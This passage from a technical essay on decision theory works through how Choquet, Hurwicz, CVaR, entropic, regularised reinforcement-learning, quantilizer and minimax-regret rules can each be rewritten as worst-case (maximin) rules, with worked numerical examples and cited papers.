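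The two agree because this capacity is convex, meaning that v(A) + v(B) is never more than v(A or B) + v(A and B). The core of a capacity is the set of distributions that give every event at least its capacity. Here it contains every distribution with red at 1/3. Gilboa and Schmeidler cite Schmeidler's earlier result that a capacity is convex exactly when the Choquet score of every action is its lowest expected utility over the core. So a Choquet chooser is a maximin chooser in every decision problem exactly when the capacity is convex. Xia (2020), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, links convexity to hedging by stating that a Choquet chooser is uncertainty averse if and only if the capacity is convex.

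The Hurwicz rule over all distributions is also a Choquet rule. Its capacity is 1 − t for every event that is neither impossible nor certain, so the steps above give the lowest utility plus 1 − t times the gap between the lowest and highest. For t = 0.7 and three states, the capacity isn't convex, because states 1 and 2 have capacities of 0.3 each, which add up to 0.6, while "state 1 or state 2" has a capacity of only 0.3. With two states, that event is certain and has a capacity of 1, so convexity requires only that 2(1 − t) ≤ 1, or t ≥ ½.

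Denœux extends the Hurwicz rule to beliefs that put weight on groups of states. In the urn, the weight is 1/3 on red and 2/3 on the pair of black and yellow, so the rule adds 1/3 of the utility on red to 2/3 of a Hurwicz average of the utilities on black and yellow. He mentions Thomas Strat's proposal to read t as the chooser's subjective probability that the ambiguity will resolve unfavourably.

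Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, applies the same arithmetic to known probabilities. A weighting function ψ turns the probability of each event into a capacity, v(A) = ψ(P(A)). If ψ is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as the probability rises, the capacity is convex too. Suppose ψ(p) = p² and someone tosses a fair coin. Heads and tails each have a capacity of ¼, and a bet that yields 100 on heads and 0 on tails is worth 25. The core contains every distribution that gives heads a probability between ¼ and ¾. The bettor knows that the coin is fair but values the bet as a maximin chooser would who considered all of these distributions possible.

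Many weighting functions that psychologists have estimated don't have this shape. Laeven and Stadje (2023) note in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* that experiments often find S-shaped or inverse S-shaped functions. An inverse S-shaped function gives small probabilities too much weight. If ψ(0.1) = 0.2, each of ten equally likely lottery tickets for one prize is worth 0.2 of the prize's utility. An equal mix of the ten yields 0.1 of that utility for sure, so it is worth only 0.1. The core is empty because no distribution can give ten exclusive events a probability of 0.2 each.

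Laeven and Stadje combine the two kinds of caution in one of their models, where a person weights the known probabilities within each state and takes the worst case over the unknown probabilities of the states. With a convex weighting function, the weighted score within each state is a minimum over a core, so the combined score is a minimum over a larger set of probabilities.

### An optimist and a pessimist

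The Hurwicz rule and Choquet rules with non-convex capacities fail only on uncertainty aversion. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2019), in *Boolean Representations of Preferences under Ambiguity*, found what remains of the theorem without that condition. The published version, by Chandrasekher and colleagues, merged this work with an independent paper by Madhav Chandrasekher and renamed the result dual-self expected utility. A ranking satisfies the other conditions exactly when it has a score of the form

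V(a) = max over P in 𝒫 of min over μ in P of E_μ[U(a)],

where 𝒫 is a collection of probability sets. An imaginary optimist picks a set from the collection, and a pessimist then picks the worst distribution in it. Maximin is the case in which the collection contains just one set. For maximax every set contains just one distribution, which leaves the pessimist with nothing to choose. The Hurwicz rule uses the sets tΘ + (1 − t)μ, one for each μ in Θ. Xia extended the theorem to infinitely many states.

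The proof starts with a collection of sets, one for each action. The set P_b for action b contains every distribution under which the expected utility of b is at least V(b). If the optimist picks P_b when scoring b, the pessimist can't choose a distribution that gives b a score below V(b).

One also has to check that P_b never makes another action a look better than its own score. Suppose it did, so that the expected utility of a was above V(a) under every distribution in P_b. By a standard duality result for linear inequalities, there would be numbers k ≥ 0 and ε > 0 for which

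U(a) − V(a) ≥ k(U(b) − V(b)) + ε

in every state. The left side scores 0, because V is constant-additive, and the right side scores ε, because V is also positively homogeneous. By monotonicity 0 would have to be at least ε, which is impossible. Chandrasekher and colleagues go on to trim these sets so that they contain no redundant distributions.

The theorem gives a reduction for a single problem, by the argument that closed the previous section. Let P* be the set that the optimist picks for the action with the highest score on the menu. A maximin chooser with the set P* then picks that action too. By the theorem, this argument applies to every ranking that satisfies all the conditions except uncertainty aversion. For the Hurwicz rule, P* is Kosoy's set tΘ + (1 − t)μ*. The general recipe P_b gives the same set in the three-state example, because f is worth at least its score of 3 under exactly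 those distributions that give state 1 probability at least 0.3.

Whether a single set works for all problems depends on how much the optimist's sets overlap. A distribution is relevant if it belongs to the smallest closed, convex set that contains the beliefs the two players end up using. Chandrasekher and colleagues proved that the person is uncertainty averse exactly when each of the optimist's sets contains all the relevant distributions, in which case the optimist's choice makes no difference.

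For the Hurwicz rule with t = 0.7 and no information, the distributions common to all the sets are those that give each state a probability of at least 0.3. These are also the relevant distributions when there are two states, but not when there are three. For example, the players score the row (10, 5, 0) with probabilities of 0.3, 0 and 0.7, and this distribution is outside some of the optimist's sets because it gives state 2 a probability of 0.

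Θ itself is not the relevant set in either example. Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci hoped to separate what a person believes from how they react to it, and they gave axioms for Hurwicz choosers whose Θ is exactly the relevant set. Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011), in *The [alpha]-MEU model*, showed that only t = 0 and t = 1 satisfy these axioms when there are finitely many states.

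The Hurwicz rule also can't fit some of the evidence. Frick and colleagues cite an experiment in which German subjects were on average averse to ambiguity in bets on American geography but attracted to it in bets on German geography. Someone who follows the Hurwicz rule has the same attitude to ambiguity for every event: averse if t is above ½ and attracted if t is below ½. A larger collection of sets can represent a person who has both attitudes.

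### Rules that leave actions unranked

All the rules so far give every action a score. Two other rules for probability sets, maximality and E-admissibility, only sort the menu into permitted and forbidden actions. Under maximality, an action is permitted unless some other action has a higher expected utility under every distribution in Θ. E-admissibility is stricter and permits an action only if it has the highest expected utility on the menu under at least one distribution in Θ.

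Suppose there are two states and Θ contains every distribution.

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | Maximality | E-admissibility | Maximin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 0 | permitted | permitted | 0 |
| g | 0 | 10 | permitted | permitted | 0 |
| h | 4 | 4 | permitted | forbidden | 4 |
| j | 3 | 3 | forbidden | forbidden | 3 |

Maximin picks h even though h is not the best option under any distribution. Under each distribution, either f or g is worth at least 5, which is more than h is worth, but no single option beats h under all of them.

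Maximin can match a single verdict of this kind. If p is between 0.4 and 0.6, then f, g and h all have a maximin score of 4 and j has 3, which matches the verdict of maximality. But suppose f is improved slightly, to (11, 1). Maximality still permits g, which does better in state 2, but maximin rules it out because the improved f scores 5. A different set, with p between 0.3 and 0.6, would match the new verdict, but no single set matches both, because g would need the same score as two versions of f whose scores always differ by 1. Under maximality there is no preference between g and either version of f, although the improved version is plainly better than the original, so "no preference" can't mean a tie. The ranking is therefore incomplete, which violates Gilboa and Schmeidler's first condition.

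Any single E-admissible action can be trivially reduced to a maximin choice. It is best under some distribution, so a maximin chooser whose set contains only that distribution also picks it. But this reduction doesn't capture that the other E-admissible actions were permitted too.

Rules of this type differ in how strict a condition one action must meet to rank above another. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) compares three. The strictest ranks f above g only if the worst case of f is at least as good as the best case of g. Truman Bewley's unanimity rule, whose comparisons are the basis of maximality, requires f to do at least as well as g under every distribution. The paper's own "hope-and-prepare" rule requires only that f have both a better worst case and a better best case than g. In the stock table from the first section, f4 ranges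 from 22 to 76 and f2 from 2 to 70, so the hope-and-prepare rule ranks f4 higher. The unanimity rule can't rank them, because f2 pays more in scenario 1.

A person who must choose between options that a ranking doesn't compare needs some way to complete the ranking. Bardier and colleagues proved that any completion of a hope-and-prepare ranking that satisfies the conditions of the dual-self theorem is a Hurwicz ranking, possibly with different probability sets for the worst and best cases. They credit Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq with a similar result for Bewley's rule. Unlike the incomplete rules, the completed rankings allow the one-problem reduction.

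## Why do risk-averse and regularised rules amount to worst-case rules?

The choosers so far have mostly been unsure of the odds. A gambler at a roulette wheel knows the odds exactly and can still be cautious, because a bet with a good average can end badly. Let P be the single distribution this gambler accepts. Several standard ways of being cautious with a known P are worst-case rules over distributions near P. These rules keep the same probability set, or the same offsets, for every menu, whereas Kosoy's reduction of the Hurwicz rule needed a new set for each menu.

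### The worst fifth of the outcomes

Suppose a bet pays a whole number from 1 to 10, each with probability 0.1, so that its average is 5.5. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average of the worst share β of outcomes. With β = 0.2, the worst fifth consists of the payoffs 1 and 2, and the bet is worth 1.5. (Banks usually apply the measure to losses, which reverses the sign.)

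Taking the worst case over a set of probability distributions gives the same number. Let Θ contain every distribution Q that assigns each event at most 1/β times its probability under P. Here 1/β is 5, so no payoff can have a probability above 0.5. The lowest expected payoff is 1.5, which comes from giving payoffs 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each.

The lowest expectation over the set always equals the average over the worst share β of P. If a Q in the set leaves some outcome below its cap while a better outcome has positive probability, moving probability from the better outcome to the worse one lowers the expectation. The worst Q therefore fills outcomes to their caps, starting with the worst, until the probability runs out. Each cap is 1/β times the outcome's probability under P, so the outcomes filled this way make up a share β of P, and the expectation under Q is the average over that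 share. If the last outcome is only partly filled, only that fraction of its cases counts towards the share. With β = 0.25 the cap is 0.4, and the worst Q puts 0.4 on 1, 0.4 on 2 and the remaining 0.2 on 3. The expectation is 1.8, which is the average over the worst quarter of cases, including half of those in which the bet pays 3.

CVaR is a coherent risk measure, meaning that it meets the conditions Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed in the late 1990s for a sensible measure of financial risk. A risk measure is the amount of capital that a position requires, so it is a score with the sign reversed. In terms of scores, their conditions are the four properties that characterise maximin over a fixed probability set, except that they replace concavity with the requirement that two positions held together score at least the sum of their separate scores.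 Given positive homogeneity (scaling a position scales its score), this requirement is equivalent to concavity, so with finitely many states every coherent risk measure is a maximin score with the sign reversed.

Value at risk, an older measure that banks and regulators still use widely, is not coherent. Laeven and Stadje define it as the capital needed to avoid a shortfall over a given period with a chosen probability. Suppose a bank can lend 100 to one of two borrowers or 50 to each, and each borrower has an independent 4% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. At the 95% level, a single loan needs no capital, because the chance of a loss is below 5%. The split loan needs 50, because the chance of at least one default is 7.84%. A maximin chooser who found the two single loans equally good could not find an even split worse. Under CVaR at β = 0.05, the split is better, with an expected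 loss of 51.6 in the worst twentieth of cases compared with 80 for a single loan.

CVaR is also a case of the rank-dependent rule from the previous section, which turns the probability of each event into a decision weight. In Laeven and Stadje's version the weighting function is

ψ(p) = max(p − (1 − β), 0)/β,

which is zero up to 1 − β and then rises in a straight line to 1. This function is convex, so the rule is maximin over the core of the weights, in which each event A has a probability of at least ψ(P(A)). Applied to the complement of an event, that condition limits the event's own probability to 1/β times what P gives it, which is the density cap again.

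Calling this maximin can mislead, because Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory uses probability sets only for unknown odds. A person who follows it values a bet with known odds at its expected utility. Laeven and Stadje point out that theories of this type therefore provide no foundation for using tail measures such as CVaR when the probabilities are given. A CVaR chooser who is sure of P uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula, but the distributions in Θ do not represent anything the chooser is uncertain about.

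### The entropic rule

CVaR ignores everything outside the worst share. The entropic rule takes every outcome into account but gives more influence to the bad ones. It scores an action by

−(1/θ) log E_P[exp(−θU)],

where log is the natural logarithm and θ > 0 measures caution. Consider a fair coin toss for a utility of 0 or 10, with θ = 0.2. The average of exp(−θU) is (1 + e⁻²)/2, or about 0.568, which gives a score of about 2.83. The expected utility is 5.

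The worst-case form uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(Q‖P) = sum over states s of Q(s) log(Q(s)/P(s)).

It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives some probability to a state that P rules out. The claim is that

−(1/θ) log E_P[exp(−θU)] = min over Q of { E_Q[U] + (1/θ) KL(Q‖P) }.

The proof takes a few lines. Write Z for E_P[exp(−θU)], and let Q* be the distribution that tilts P towards low utilities:

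Q*(s) = P(s) exp(−θU(s))/Z.

Substituting Q* into the definition of the divergence gives, for any Q,

KL(Q‖Q*) = KL(Q‖P) + θ E_Q[U] + log Z.

Dividing by θ and rearranging,

E_Q[U] + (1/θ) KL(Q‖P) = −(1/θ) log Z + (1/θ) KL(Q‖Q*).

Only the last term on the right depends on Q. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Q = Q*, so the minimum is −(1/θ) log Z.

For the coin toss, Q* assigns probability 0.5/0.568 ≈ 0.88 to the utility of 0. The expected utility under Q* is about 1.19, and the divergence of 0.328 adds 1.64, which brings the total back to 2.83. So an entropic chooser who knows the coin is fair scores the bet like someone who thinks it may be loaded but finds heavy loading less plausible than slight loading.

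Ranking options by entropic score is the same as ranking them by the expected value of −exp(−θU), so the chooser maximises ordinary expected utility with a more sharply curved utility function. If U is an amount of money, the chooser is the textbook investor with constant absolute risk aversion, whose willingness to take a given bet doesn't depend on their wealth. This investor is both a Bayesian with the prior P and a worst-case chooser with offsets.

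### Penalties and limits

Both rules fit the variational preferences of Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini, who gave axioms for them in 2006. The score is

min over Q of { E_Q[U] + c(Q) },

where c(Q) is a convex penalty that is never negative and is zero for at least one distribution. The penalty is an offset, and a high value marks a hypothesis as implausible. If c is zero on a probability set and infinite outside it, the rule is maximin over that set, and CVaR is the case in which the set is the one with the density cap. If c(Q) is (1/θ)KL(Q‖P), the result is the entropic rule, which economists know as the multiplier preferences of Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent. In their setting P is an approximate model of the economy, and the policymaker suspects that the truth is an unspecified model close to it. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2009), in *A more robust definition of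 multiple priors*, multiply the divergence by θ where the formula here divides by it, so in their notation a higher θ means less caution.

Variational preferences do not require positive homogeneity, one of the four properties of a maximin score. In the geometric proof for maximin, that property forces each flat surface above the score to pass through the origin. Without it, a surface can have a nonzero height there, and this height is the penalty c(Q). Ghirardato and Siniscalchi give an economic reason for dropping homogeneity. The maximin axiom that implies it, certainty independence, makes a person with linear utility equally averse to ambiguity whether the stakes are pennies or a fortune.

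The stakes matter a great deal under the entropic rule. The table compares it with a constrained worst-case rule, which allows every distribution with a divergence from P of at most 0.328, without penalising any of them. That limit is the divergence from P of the entropic rule's worst-case distribution for the coin toss for 10.

| Coin toss for | Entropic: worst probability of 0 | Entropic score | Constrained: worst probability of 0 | Constrained score |
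|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 0.73 | 1.90 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 0 or 10 | 0.88 | 2.83 | 0.88 | 1.19 |
| 0 or 20 | 0.98 | 3.37 | 0.88 | 2.38 |

The constrained score is maximin over a fixed set, so it doubles when the stakes double. The entropic score hardly rises, because with more at stake a larger distortion of the odds lowers expected utility by more than its penalty adds. However large the prize, the score never exceeds (log 2)/θ ≈ 3.47, the penalty for treating the 0 as certain. No fixed probability set can reproduce these scores or even the ranking, because the entropic chooser prefers a sure 3 to the toss for 10 but prefers the toss for 5 to a sure 1.5, even though the second choice only halves every utility in the first.

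Replacing a penalty with a limit can change the choice, even for one menu, if the limit is set at the divergence from P of the winning action's worst distribution. Offered the toss for 10 or a sure 2, the entropic chooser values the toss at 2.83 and takes it. The worst distribution for the toss has a divergence of 0.328. With that as the limit and no penalty, the toss is worth only 1.19, so the chooser takes the sure 2.

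The conversion works if the menu includes every mixture of its actions. The entropic chooser then does best by putting about 69% of the stake on the toss and 31% on the sure 2. The worst distribution for this mixture gives the 10 a probability of 0.2, which makes the toss, the sure 2 and all their mixtures worth exactly 2. A maximin chooser who allows every distribution up to this one's divergence, 0.19, can therefore do no better than the same mixture. The minimax theorem guarantees that whenever a finite menu includes all mixtures of its actions, some distribution is the worst one for the winning action and no other action does better under it.

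### Regularised policies in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which moves earn the most reward. Its policy gives the probability of each move in each state of its environment, and the whole policy is the action in the decision-theoretic sense. Developers often regularise the policy by subtracting a penalty from its expected reward. One common penalty is the KL divergence between the policy π and a reference policy π₀. Another method, maximum entropy reinforcement learning, adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is.

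Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that such a policy is a solution to a worst-case problem about rewards. In a single state, let r(a) be the reward for move a, and let η be the strength of the penalty. An imaginary adversary subtracts Δ(a) from the reward for each move, where a negative Δ(a) is an increase. The adversary must keep the average of exp(Δ/η) under the reference policy at or below 1. For any Δ that meets this limit,

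E_π[Δ] − η KL(π‖π₀) = η E_π[log(π₀ exp(Δ/η)/π)] ≤ η log E_π₀[exp(Δ/η)] ≤ 0.

The first inequality holds because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. So the adversary can't cost the policy more than η KL(π‖π₀). The choice Δ(a) = η log(π(a)/π₀(a)) costs exactly that much and stays within the limit. Therefore

E_π[r] − η KL(π‖π₀) = min over permitted Δ of E_π[r − Δ].

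The limit depends on π₀ and η but not on π, so this is maximin over a fixed set of reward functions. The result extends to many states if the adversary faces a separate limit in each. The formula is the entropic duality with the roles exchanged, because the penalty applies to the agent's own probabilities instead of the adversary's distorted ones.

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate their result with two moves, with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, and a reference policy that picks each move half the time. The formulas give the following optimal policies and worst-case changes.

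| Penalty strength η | Probability of the better move | Change to its reward | Change to the other reward | Both rewards after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.953 | −0.064 | +0.236 | 1.036 |
| 1 | 0.574 | −0.139 | +0.161 | 0.961 |
| 10 | 0.507 | −0.149 | +0.151 | 0.951 |

In each row, the adversary makes the two moves equally good, just as the worst distribution made the coin toss and the sure 2 equally good. The agent therefore gains nothing by shifting probability from one move to the other. Brekelmans and colleagues confirmed this in a grid world where an agent picks up a reward while avoiding water.

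Because of this limit, a regularised policy is protected against errors in the relative rewards of the moves, but not against a reward function that overstates the reward for every move. The adversary can never lower the reward for every move at once, because the average of exp(Δ/η) would then exceed 1. Even if it raises the rewards for all the other moves enormously, it can lower the reward for a single move a only by less than η log(1/π₀(a)), which is about 0.69 for two equally likely moves and η = 1.

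The entropy bonus leads to the same policy as a KL penalty with a uniform reference, because the two scores differ only by a constant, but that constant changes the guarantee. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) analyses the bonus directly and finds a worst-case reward of r − log π (at η = 1), which is above r for every move whose probability is between 0 and 1. With rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, the entropy-regularised score is 1.65, which is higher than either reward, so it can be a guaranteed minimum only for reward functions that give higher rewards than the original. Eysenbach and Levine say that the method is not robust with respect to the reward function it was trained on. Brekelmans and colleagues attribute this odd conclusion to leaving out the reference policy. With the reference included, the original reward function is within the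 limit.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a more general duality. It covers any objective that is concave in how often the agent visits each state and makes each move there, including imitation of an expert. In their version the adversary may choose any bounded reward function but incurs a penalty that depends on the objective. They also proved that the regularised policy is optimal for the worst-case reward function. For entropy regularisation, however, every policy is optimal for that function, because all policies earn the same reward under it, as a step in one of their proofs shows.

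Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, started instead from the rewards that the agent should guard against. If the rewards in a state can be anything within a Euclidean distance α of their estimates, the worst case subtracts α‖π‖ from the policy's expected reward, where ‖π‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of the moves. A policy that always makes the same move loses α, and one that divides its probability equally among n moves loses only α/√n. For rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 and α = 0.5, always making the better move guarantees 0.60, while making it 73% of the time guarantees 0.63. Derman and colleagues also found sets of rewards that produce the KL and entropy penalties, but these sets depend on the policy, so the list of hypotheses changes with the action.

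| Result | Regulariser | Reward changes allowed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brekelmans and colleagues | KL penalty of strength η | Average of exp(Δ/η) under π₀ at most 1 in each state | Policy and reference are proper probability distributions |
| Eysenbach and Levine | Entropy bonus | A limit on the log of the summed exp(Δ), averaged over the states the policy visits | Finite rewards; every move has positive probability |
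| Husain and colleagues | Any concave objective | Any bounded change, at a penalty | Compact sets of states and moves |
| Derman and colleagues | α‖π‖ | Total distance of at most α in each state | Known transitions between states |

These equivalences concern rewards. Eysenbach and Levine also have a result for changes in the environment's dynamics, but it gives only a lower bound on worst-case performance. It also requires the agent to train on a different, more pessimistic reward function, which can be hard to compute.

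Derman and colleagues measured how much computing time the equivalence saves. They used a five-by-five grid in which the agent starts at a random position and the run ends at one of two goals, worth 1 and 10. They calculated the worst-case value of a policy that moves at random, allowing both rewards and dynamics to vary. One method solved a minimisation problem at every step, and the other subtracted a regulariser. Both gave the same value, which supports the equivalence, but the first took 54.8 seconds on average over five runs and the second took 0.02 seconds. Finding the best policy took 118.6 seconds with the minimisations and 0.03 seconds with the regulariser. These results come from a problem small enough for the slow method to finish.

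Eysenbach and Levine tested robustness in a simulated task of inserting a peg into a hole. They trained one agent with the entropy bonus and one without, and then searched for the shift in the hole's position that hurt each agent's performance most. Both agents succeeded almost every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the agent with the bonus succeeded, and with larger shifts neither did. The agent with the bonus had learned many routes to the hole, while the other always took the same one. The result fits the theory, although the theory is weaker for changes in the dynamics, such as a shifted hole.

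Too much regularisation can lower performance. Husain and colleagues trained agents on distorted rewards and measured their performance on the true ones. In a pendulum swing-up task, they added about 5 to every reward of −5 or less, which made poor positions look better than they were. Some entropy bonus improved the true score, but the largest bonus they tried made it worse. They found the same pattern with a simulated running robot. Because they chose the distortions by hand, these results are only weak evidence about the worst case.

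An earlier paper, Eysenbach and Levine's *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), gives a reduction in the opposite direction. For any collection of reward functions, there is a single reward function whose maximum entropy policy solves the worst-case problem over the collection. The proof takes a policy π* that solves the problem and sets the reward to log π*. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that finding this reward therefore still requires solving the worst-case problem. Kosoy's set for the Hurwicz rule also has to be constructed from the solution.

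### Pessimism about a learned reward model

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, and then adjust the language model to score well on it, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Brekelmans and colleagues mention learning from human preferences as a setting where protection against errors in the reward matters especially. The duality gives a precise statement of how much protection the penalty provides. Let e(a) be the amount by which the reward model overrates answer a. Then

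true expected reward ≥ E_π[r] − η KL(π‖π₀) − η log E_π₀[exp(e/η)].

This follows from the same inequality as before, after subtracting a constant from e to bring it within the adversary's limit. The first two terms are the score that training maximises. The last term is a penalty for the reward model's errors, averaged over answers from the original model.

Because of the exponential, a few large errors can lower the guarantee more than many small ones. Suppose the reward model is correct except on one in 10,000 of the original model's answers, which it overrates by 10. With η = 1, the guarantee falls by 1.16. If the reward model overrates those same answers by 20, the guarantee falls by 10.8. Raising η to 5 reduces that fall from 10.8 to 0.03. But the stronger penalty also keeps the language model closer to the original, so training can improve it less.

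A more direct form of pessimism is to train several reward models and rely on the lowest score, which is maximin with the reward models as hypotheses. The result depends on whether the developer takes the minimum before or after averaging over answers. Suppose one model scores answers X and Y at 8 and 2, a second scores them at 2 and 8, and both score a third answer, Z, at 4. If the developer takes the lowest score for each answer, X and Y get 2 and Z gets 4, so Z is best. If the developer instead averages each policy's scores under each model and then takes the lowest average, the best policy is to answer X half the time and Y half the time, which averages 5 under either model. The first method is maximin over a larger set, in which the adversary can switch reward models from one answer to the next, so mixing answers offers no protection. Neither method helps with an error that all the reward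 models share, and models trained on the same comparisons may share many.

### Quantilizers

The density cap behind CVaR also appears in Jessica Taylor's proposal for limiting what an AI system can do in pursuit of a flawed goal. Her proposed system, a quantilizer, starts with a base distribution over actions, for example the actions a person might take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by estimated utility and draws at random from the top share q of the base distribution.

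Suppose the base distribution covers ten equally likely actions with estimated utilities from 1 to 10, and q = 0.2. The quantilizer picks one of the two actions with the highest utilities, each with probability 0.5, for an average of 9.5. CVaR is the average of the two lowest utilities, 1.5. Both rules use the same set of distributions, those in which no action has more than five times its original probability. The agent picks the best distribution from this set in quantilization, whereas an imaginary adversary picks the worst in CVaR.

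The cap limits the harm from anything that the estimate leaves out. Let C be a cost that is never negative but is otherwise unknown. A quantilizer gives each action at most 1/q times its base probability, so adding up probability times cost gives

E_quantilizer[C] ≤ (1/q) E_base[C].

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, and the one with the highest estimated utility does 5,000 units of hidden harm. The base distribution has an expected harm of 5. A maximiser always takes the harmful action. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 chooses among 200 actions and has an expected harm of 25, which equals the bound. The bound is useful only if the base distribution is fairly safe, and it weakens as q shrinks and the quantilizer gets closer to a maximiser.

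The bound holds for every non-negative cost only if the cap holds. If a policy exceeded the cap on some action, a cost on that action alone would break the bound. A quantilizer is therefore the policy with the highest estimated utility among all those that satisfy the bound for every possible cost. This makes it a worst-case rule with offsets, which scores a policy by its lowest value, over all non-negative costs C, of

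E_policy[U − C] + (1/q) E_base[C].

If a policy respects the cap, the worst case is C = 0, so its score is its estimated utility. If the policy exceeds the cap on some action, the adversary can lower the score without limit by raising C on that action.

A limit on KL divergence gives no such bound. Suppose an action has a base probability of one in a million and a hidden loss of a million, so the base distribution's expected loss from it is 1. A policy that takes this action 1% of the time and otherwise follows the base distribution has a KL divergence of about 0.08, but its expected loss from the action is 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a much larger divergence, log 10 ≈ 2.3, but its expected loss from the action is at most 10.

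## Can regret and "good enough" rules be rewritten as maximin?

A chooser using minimax regret wants an action that never falls far short of the best one available, and a chooser using a satisficing rule wants a result that is good enough. Both rules become worst-case rules if the chooser scores actions by a quantity other than utility. For minimax regret, that quantity depends on which actions are available.

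### Regret as an offset

Let V(μ) be the highest expected utility that any action on the menu has under the distribution μ, so that an action's regret is V(μ) − E_μ[U(a)]. Reversing the sign of every regret turns minimax regret into a search for the action with the highest value of

min over μ in Θ of { E_μ[U(a)] − V(μ) }.

So minimax regret is maximin with an offset for each hypothesis. The offset here, V(μ), adjusts for how well anyone could do if μ were true, whereas the penalties in the previous section gave implausible hypotheses less influence.

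Suppose there are two states and the chooser allows every probability distribution over them. Action x yields utility 8 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, while y yields 2 in state 1 and 5 in state 2. The best available utilities are 8 in state 1 and 5 in state 2. Subtracting these gives x values of 0 and −5, and y values of −6 and 0. Minimax regret picks x because its worst value is −5, compared with −6 for y. Maximin without these offsets picks y, which guarantees at least 2.

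*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) explains why planners of energy projects might want this adjustment. In a disaster scenario, every plan may be expensive and cost nearly the same. A planner who minimises the highest cost will then choose the plan that is slightly cheaper in the disaster, even if it costs much more in every other scenario. In this way, the cost of hydrogen pipes for home heating could determine how much generating capacity a country builds, although the two are unrelated. Regret removes any cost that is the same for every plan.

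The offset V(μ) compares an action with what someone who knew the odds would choose. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, compare it with what someone who knew the state would choose, so their offset is the best utility in each state, averaged under μ. Both offsets rank actions the same way if Θ contains every distribution, but the rankings can differ if it doesn't. For example, if Θ limits the probability of state 1 to between 0.2 and 0.7, the largest regret relative to someone who knows the odds is 2.8 for x and 2.7 for y, so y is chosen. The largest regrets become 4 for x and 4.2 for y when the comparison is with someone who knows the state, so x is chosen instead.

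Changing the probability set was enough to reproduce the Hurwicz rule's choice from any one menu, but it is sometimes not enough for minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary give an example in which no single prior supports the minimax regret choice, and in the next table no probability set does either. Here p is the lowest probability that the set gives to state 1, and q is the lowest it gives to state 2.

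| Action | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret | Maximin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 + 6p |
| w | 6 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| f | 16 | 0 | 12 | 16p |
| g | 0 | 12 | 16 | 12q |

Minimax regret picks v. Maximin ranks v at least as high as w only if p is at least 0.5, and at least as high as f only if p is at most 0.3. No p meets both conditions, so without offsets, even the weaker kind of reduction fails here.

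Minimax regret can again be rewritten as maximin if the menu includes every mixture of its actions, because the minimax theorem applies as it did to the entropic rule. For x and y, the best mixture puts 6/11 on x and has a regret of about 2.7 in both states. This mixture is an optimal choice if state 1 has probability 5/11, so it is also a maximin choice over the set containing only that distribution.

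### Other guarantees as offsets

Kosoy pointed out that many other performance guarantees have the same form. Let f(μ) be any level of expected utility that a policy π should reach if hypothesis μ is true. The policy reaches this level under every hypothesis exactly when the minimum of E_μ[U(π)] − f(μ) over μ is at least zero. She stated this for learning agents, in the limit where an agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.

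| Choice of f(μ) | What the policy guarantees |
|---|---|
| A constant c for μ in Θ, no requirement elsewhere | Expected utility of at least c under every hypothesis in Θ |
| V(μ) − ε | Regret of at most ε |
| E_μ[U(π₀)] | Results at least as good as those of a fixed policy π₀ |

The function f can have any shape. A policy's expected utility under the average of two hypotheses is the average of its expected utilities under each. So if the policy meets the requirements for both hypotheses, it also achieves the average of those requirements under the average hypothesis. Raising f to that average wherever f is lower therefore doesn't make the requirement stricter. Doing this to V(μ) over all distributions produces Halpern and Leung's offset, which is why the two versions of regret agree in that case.

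Comparing each option with a fixed policy avoids the dependence on the menu. Suppose the current policy, b, earns 6 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. If b stays on the menu, it scores zero, so the winner can't do worse than b under any hypothesis. This can be very restrictive. If the chooser allows every distribution, x can't replace b, because relative to b it gains 2 in state 1 but loses 1 in state 2. If the chooser is sure that state 1 has probability at least ½, x has an expected advantage over b of at least 0.5 and replaces it.

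Kosoy extended the form further with the Nirvana trick, which makes the agent plan as if a predictor always guesses its policy correctly. The requirement can then depend on the policy as well as the hypothesis. For example, it can be that a particular change would not improve the policy. It can also rule out policies that need too much computation, by setting the utility required of them to the maximum possible.

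She acknowledged that a more general framework contains less information and imposes fewer useful constraints. If nearly any goal has this form, a designer learns very little from the form alone about what an agent should do. She still considered the framework the right starting point because it provides a common language for stating goals. The substantive work is then to prove which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn, and how much data and computation it needs.

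### How an unwanted option changes the choice

Suppose that the chooser who picked x over y is also offered z, which pays nothing in state 1 and 12 in state 2.

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret without z | Largest regret with z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| y | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| z | 0 | 12 | | 8 |

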